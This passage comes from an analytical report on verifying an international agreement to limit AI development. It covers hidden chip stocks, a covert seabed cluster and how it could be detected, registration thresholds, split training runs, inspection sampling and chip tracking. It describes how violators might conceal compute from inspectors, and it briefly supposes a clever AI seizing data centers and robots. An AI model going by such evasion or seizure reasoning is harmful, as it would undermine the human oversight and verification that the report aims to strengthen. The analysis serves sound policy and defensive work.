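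In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so shares of world compute can be converted to H100-equivalents. The power figures below assume about half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

| Estimate of the hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | All-in power |
|---|---|---|---|
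| Low end of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 100 MW |
| Amount assumed in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 260 MW |
| Supplement's median as a co-author reported it | 1 million | 0.5% | 530 MW |
| Median as a reader of the supplement reported it | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 790 MW |
| High end of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1,500 MW |

The two medians are inconsistent. A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of the world total only if that total were 300 million, so the two figures may come from different dates or editions of the model. The 1.5 million is also the amount a project could divert at the outset, before allowing for the chance that foreign intelligence services find it later.

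These shares look optimistic beside the record on smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and even its low estimate was 1.4%, the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, which assumes a joint search with access to manufacturers' records, whereas the smuggled chips escaped export controls. But the search would have to find most of the chips that had already leaked, in a country whose government might be helping to hide them. People at the AI Futures Project call their uncertainty here substantial and say that team members had different intuitions.

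### What it costs to hide 100,000 chips under the sea

Teague and colleagues examined an extreme way to house a hidden cluster, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed steel pods on the seabed. They expected power and cooling to be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within what submarine power cables already carry, and seawater would cool it with little electricity. Microsoft's Project Natick, an experimental underwater data center, used only 3% of its electricity for cooling at a depth of 11 metres.

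The cluster would need 75 to 100 underwater pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has independently verified a pod that large. Natick's main test used a single vessel that drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips.

Repairs are the hardest part. Over two years Natick lost fewer than 1% of its servers, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the pod was filled with nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock a cable loose. But a training cluster also depends on many optical connections, which can fail even in nitrogen. A technician usually fixes one by unplugging it and plugging it back in, or by cleaning dust off the fibre. Nobody can do that in a sealed pod until a ship lifts it to the surface.

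At the rate of interruptions per chip in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Subsea Cloud, which sells underwater pods, claims it can retrieve a pod in four to 16 hours, but no one has verified this at scale. The operators would have to install many spare chips and connections in advance and accept a much slower run.

Teague and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the underwater site. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt implies that an ordinary land site of 150 to 200 megawatts would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion. Pressure vessels, cable ships and spare equipment would add to that cost for the underwater version. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state would attempt it, and only if concealment mattered more to it than cost or speed.

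The pods would be hard to detect once they were running. In the worst case considered, 200 megawatts of heat enters shallow summer water across a front 100 metres wide. A current of 0.17 metres a second, slower than most coastal currents, would keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. A listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the pods to detect the sound of their transformers, which would usually put it inside the host country's 22-kilometre territorial waters. A small robotic submarine could map the site with sonar, but the host country might well detect it, so the agreement would have to allow such surveys explicitly. A country that refused them would attract suspicion.

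Construction would be much easier to see. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and they do so in a few large shipyards that satellites already photograph. That list is a fair guide to which countries could make the pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the required size. Commercial ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched its transmitter off. Repair ships returning to the same place would later reveal the site again.

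For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think a violator would prefer a site on land, either underground or disguised as an industrial building. Ordinary lorries can deliver the equipment, staff can come and go unnoticed, and technicians can reach a broken part in minutes. Such a site might be easier to detect once running, but they expect its easier construction to outweigh that.

Their ranking is a persuasive guide to which option a violator would prefer, but it is much weaker evidence on whether that option would work. They compare the alternatives in a single paragraph and do not estimate how easily anyone would find a disguised 150-megawatt site. Few industrial buildings use 150 megawatts around the clock. The upper-limit method used earlier gives at most about 3,000 such loads in the United States, and the real number must be far smaller.

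### Whether a small share could catch up

Plan A argues that a hidden cluster would matter little as long as lawful developers had vastly more computing power. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times the covert project's 500,000. The plan expands computing power and restrains progress in algorithms, because algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than guarded chips do. It also requires companies to publish their algorithms. One co-author estimates that 38% of all progress would reach a covert project under this publication requirement, compared with 7% if companies kept their methods as secret as possible.

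Astral Codex Ten reports the group's conclusion that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The published accounts of Plan A give the result without a short derivation, but a cruder calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose lawful developers stop at some level of ability, as Plan A has them do in the mid-2030s, having used 100 million H100-equivalents to get there. If both sides train for equally long, the covert project catches up when better algorithms have made up the difference in chips:

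*years to catch up = ln (lawful chips ÷ hidden chips) ÷ ln (yearly gain from algorithms)*

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents | 3 million hidden (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1.7× | 10 years | 7 years |
| 3× | 5 years | 3 years |

How soon the covert project would catch up depends far more on algorithmic progress than on the number of hidden chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2024, the project would catch up well within the decade or so that Plan A allows for AI safety research. The plan depends on governments slowing that progress sharply, and one critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that they can. The critic pictures an overstretched regulator trying to judge whether an Indian company's paper conceals a real advance, and thinks such regulation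 could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Halving the pace of a threefold yearly gain leaves a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, the middle row of the table.

Another commenter rejects the focus on large clusters, arguing that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. In that case, neither the ratio of chips nor finding the largest hidden sites would offer protection. A third commenter replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing. The small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give that reply some support, since the newer designs they tested helped large runs much more than small ones, but nobody has tested the pattern near the frontier.

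### If everyone else has stopped

The same cluster could be decisive under a stricter agreement. The AI Futures Project describes one such agreement, Plan S, in which the world halts AI development for decades. A critic in the discussion proposed going further and destroying many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding the industry would then take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart at once if the agreement collapsed.

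One of the scenario's authors answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a large one here. In his example, the covert project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 while negotiations over restarting AI dragged on. It could then be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody else able to respond. He did not think the outcome was obvious either way.

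Under Plan A, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a thousandth of the computing power that lawful developers use for research. After a complete halt, they could be the world's largest training cluster, able to perform about twice as much computation each year as went into Grok 4.

The critic thought this had the danger backwards. A secret AI would need factories, robots and more chips before it could do much with its intelligence, and in a world without advanced computing other countries would notice someone building them. Plan A's world would already be full of data centers and robots that a cleverer AI could try to seize. Seizing 3% of 200 million H100-equivalents, for instance, would give it 6 million, twelve times the covert project's stock.

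This is a reasonable objection to the claim that hidden chips matter only after a halt, but it is weaker for dangers that need little industrial capacity, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### Whether it would stay secret

The critic also doubted that a covert project of this size would last. He put the chance that espionage would uncover it at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it if they had already destroyed their own chip industries. The 70% is a personal guess, but spies would not have to be very good to reach it. If the project ran for ten years and 300 people knew about it, the chance of discovery would need to be about 11% a year, or one in 2,500 per person per year.

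The cluster would also shrink as its chips failed. The critic believed that most AI chips fail after about five years, and could not recall the supplement addressing this. If half of the chips fail every five years and the operators cannot replace them, 500,000 chips become 125,000 in ten years. Meta's experience suggests a somewhat slower decline, since its 220 chip and memory faults over 54 days correspond to about 9% of its chips a year, and some of those chips probably worked again after a restart. Better algorithms would still more than make up for the losses, but at the critic's failure rate the 13 years in the table would become about 20.

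It is harder to judge whether a government would attempt the project at all. The critic thought that any two countries frightened enough to accept such an agreement would be too frightened to cheat. Another commenter argued that each side could always gain power by building something slightly more capable than the agreement allowed, so frightened countries would set a lower limit and then cheat on that. The reply was that countries sometimes honour commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

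One co-author of Plan A estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the lawful developers or come close enough to force them to respond. Another estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement will break down or seriously degrade within ten years, for any reason.

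## Choosing which sites to register and inspect

A registration threshold makes any undeclared cluster above it a violation, whatever the cluster was doing. An inspector who finds AI chips then only has to count them and check the register, instead of working out what they were training. A lower threshold makes more visits conclusive, but it also requires more honest owners to register, and below some size no one could enforce it.

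### The proposed thresholds

The table converts three proposed thresholds and one lapsed American rule into chips and power. It uses the 16-bit speed of an H100, 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip and Meta's rate of work. The last column divides the world's 20.2 million AI chips by each threshold, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent.

| Rule | Threshold | H100-equivalents | All-in power | Training FLOP in a year | Clusters of that size, at most |
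|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | about 20 kW | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 100 | 120–150 kW | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 200,000 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1.2–1.5 MW | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 (lapsed) | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 100,000 | 120–150 MW | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 200 |

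Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because an unregistered cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the point at which they would ban training. They assume that the chips achieve half their 8-bit speed. At Meta's rate, the run would take nearly six years. Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

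Their other reason is that small clusters are hard to find. They think finding 100,000 chips is easy and 10,000 probably also fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They accept that even a threshold of 16 will be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be harder still. The technical body could still lower it, for instance to 8.

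Koopmanschap and Barten list the other two proposals' figures without giving reasons for them. Aguirre's figure fits his limit on total computing, because 1,000 H100s would take about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and his example requires developers to register runs of that size. Miotti and colleagues require a licence for runs of the same size, but 100 H100s would take about nine years to complete one. Their figure therefore leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve or an operator uses several sites. If either limit counts 8-bit operations, the number of H100s halves.

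According to Rahman, the American order required companies to report clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That threshold is reasonable for tracking the leading companies, but it would miss nearly every cluster small enough to disguise.

### Dividing a run among several sites

Decentralized training could let an operator split a run among sites that each fall below the threshold. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low partly to make this difficult, since with a threshold ten times lower, the operator would need at least ten times as many sites for the same run.

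Rahman calculates that splitting a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP across sites linked by ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as running it at one site, and that this ratio grows for much larger runs. The largest published run that used the methods he models took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the limit in the strictest proposed ban. His results for bigger runs are therefore extrapolations, and he considers those above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP very uncertain. He is more confident that split runs could exceed the proposed limits.

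Rahman's most specific remedy is to count chip memory as well as speed. The memory at a site limits the size of the model it can easily train, and some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed. A limit on speed alone lets some sites hold larger models than the drafters intended. Rahman would require sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register. He estimates that this would force a violator to operate about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would add about 50% to the cost of a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues now includes a memory limit.

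Rahman also rates several other measures, separating private violators from governments.

| Measure | Effect on private violators | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
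| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. Limits on internet speed would also have to cover ordinary households, and traffic monitoring fails because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes involved are not unusual.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to chip smuggling. But a program run by one country can't easily reach people who work on another government's secret project, which is why Rahman gives such a program a low rating against states.

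Investigators can also trace payments. Banks have to report large cash transactions, and splitting money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports creates a pattern that investigators can recognise. Rahman expects a private company's purchases of many small batches of chips to be traceable in a similar way.

### Many small sites or a few large ones

Suppose that a verifier has a chance *p* of exposing each of *n* sites, and that exposing one has no effect on the others. The chance of exposing at least one is

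*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

If a violator has ten sites and each has an independent 10% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is 65%. With fifty sites and a 1% chance at each, it is about 39%. The fifty sites are safer for the violator only because the chance per site fell tenfold while the number of sites rose fivefold. If the chance per site had fallen only fivefold, to 2%, the violator would have gained almost nothing, because the overall chance would be 64%.

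Dividing a run therefore helps a violator only if the chance of detecting each site falls faster than the site's size. This is true of satellite detection, because small sites lack the cooling equipment that gives away large ones. But dividing a run doesn't protect against informants, since two hundred people who know about a project can talk whether they work at one site or fifty. Rahman expects a divided project to need more people to equip and maintain the sites, which would increase the risk of a leak.

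The formula also assumes that the sites are independent, and the sites of a single project probably aren't. They may share an owner, supplier or false explanation, and an explanation that passes a test at one site will probably pass it at the others. In the extreme case, where ten sites with a 10% chance each are always exposed together, the verifier has a 10% chance of finding all ten instead of a 65% chance of finding at least one. The average number found is one in both cases. Links between sites therefore hurt a verifier who needs only one discovery to prove a violation, but help one who has to stop the run.

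Finding one site below the threshold may not prove a violation, since owning a few chips is legal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips that are networked to work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so the link between sites is itself a violation. The inspector still has to prove that the link exists, and Rahman writes that a regulator might be unable to do so. Proving it probably depends on the records and software at the site and on what the staff are willing to say.

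Training that uses newer methods can also continue after losing several sites. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites in a coordinated operation instead of one by one.

### What random inspections can find

If one of 1,000 sites is covert and inspectors visit 100 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If five are covert, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. For a 90% chance, inspectors would need to visit 900 sites in the first case and about 370 in the second.

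If inspectors visit a new random 100 sites each year, their chance of finding a single covert site that stays in use reaches 41% after five years and 65% after ten. A 90-day training run would have ended long before then, although the operators might still be using the chips.

Inspectors are much more likely to find a covert site if they have some evidence about where to look. In the earlier example, the satellite test flagged about 51 of 1,000 sites, and visiting those would find a covert site 90% of the time, compared with 5% for 51 sites chosen at random. But a violator who understood the test could choose a building that passed it. An agency with 100 visits could therefore visit the 51 flagged sites and pick 49 of the others at random, which no violator can prepare a building to avoid. Those 49 visits would give it a 5% chance of finding a site chosen to pass the test.

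So far the yardstick has been New START's 18 visits a year, a number that two countries negotiated. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, made 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. At that rate, inspectors could visit 1,000 sites nearly three times a year, but they would need about seven years to visit each of the 20,000 or so data centers above a tenth of a megawatt once.

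Those visits went mostly to declared facilities, and the early IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker identifies four countries where the agency investigated undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Its routine procedures were not the main source of discovery in any of the four. Nearly all of these cases involved countries that had not accepted the stronger inspection rules introduced in the 1990s, so a modern system might do better.

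The standard rules formally allowed special inspections of suspicious places, but in practice the IAEA could request them only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, and it rarely did. If an AI agreement set a similar political bar, its inspectors could check registered sites but could rarely inspect an unregistered building, such as a nearby cold store.

Inspectors can also question the owner before they visit. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed it as material for filtering acid. Iran said that a suspected location had been inactive for a period, but satellite images contradicted this. Baker infers from such failures that states find it hard to invent credible cover stories, though his sample would not include stories that succeeded. Questions are likely to work best when inspectors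 can check the answers against documents that someone else holds, such as a supplier's invoices.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They think covert data centers may be hard to detect, and that decentralized training will let many sites act as one, so the size of a building matters less. Chips are also closer to the activity the agreement restricts, and only a few companies make them. They would still monitor data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

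According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Their draft would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility, and would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips.

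A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. This rule would make it harder for a company to write off 100,000 chips as broken and then use them in secret.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that they examine a random sample, and Baker adapted his formula. Suppose that *M* chips are missing from a register of *N*, and that inspectors choose *k* entries at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that they discover the gap is

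*1 − (1 − M ÷ N)<sup>k</sup>*

For a 90% chance, *k* is about 2.3 × *N* ÷ *M*. The table applies this to a register of 20.2 million chips.

| Missing H100s | What they could train in 90 days | Chips to check | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 2.9 million | 14% |
| 370 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 126,000 | 0.6% |
| 3,700 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 12,600 | 0.06% |
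| 37,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1,300 | 0.006% |

Baker's figures imply that the IAEA examines roughly 165,000 items a year, including seals and containers of nuclear material. Detecting 370 missing chips would take a similar number of checks, but detecting 16 would take nearly 18 times as many. Operators also must not be able to claim that a missing chip has just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them.

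Chips might one day report their own positions. In one design, a chip exchanges coded messages with servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would need better protection against tampering. Inspectors could start physically counting chips and using cameras immediately if governments let them in.

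The main weakness of chip tracking is that sampling can't find chips nobody registered. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, quoted earlier, is that a million chips are unaccounted for. Shavit recognised the problem in 2023, when companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs. Tracking can't reliably rule out training runs small enough to use only these older chips. Shavit expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones improved.

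Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Their argument fits dangers that arise once AI reaches a fixed level of ability, while Shavit's fits dangers that depend on who is ahead.

The experts also disagree on whether owners could fit old chips with controls. Rahman writes that chips without suitable built-in software cannot take the new mechanisms. Scher and colleagues think developing the technology might take two to five years, after which engineers could retrofit tracked chips in one to two years. In either case, inspectors would first have to know where the chips were.

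### What registration asks of honest owners

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a university department with three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would own a covered cluster. The cluster would have to be registered within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and the department's government would update the register at least every 90 days. The department might also have to move the servers to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since many organisations already rent remote computers.

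Rahman rates the burden of a registry as low and notes that a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would not affect ordinary workstations or the computers that film studios use to render images. These ratings are his own judgement, and he works for MIRI.

The number of owners may be the bigger difficulty. Epoch AI traced all but about 4.5 million of the world's chips to known companies. Those 4.5 million could fill up to 280,000 clusters of 16 chips, which would take nearly a century to inspect at 2,900 visits a year. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, they could fill at most 4,500 clusters, which inspectors could visit in about a year and a half. This difference is a good reason to set one size for registration and a larger one for routine visits. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the sites in between.

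Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at every covered cluster, but they would reduce the number of sites to monitor by consolidating small clusters into larger data centers. They also consider a staged start, with clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would suit a new inspectorate, but it would give the owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

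Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. The draft allows less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, but acknowledges that other parties may find this unfair. This exception would also weaken verification, because a government could claim that a covert cluster is a sensitive site.

Shavit exempts personal computers from his system because he considers the surveillance needed to police them ethically unacceptable, and he accepts that the system therefore can't prevent small training runs. That exemption becomes harder to maintain as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the registration threshold has to fall at the same rate, and a threshold of 16 H100s would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers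 would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try, and this is one of their main arguments for also restricting research into better algorithms.
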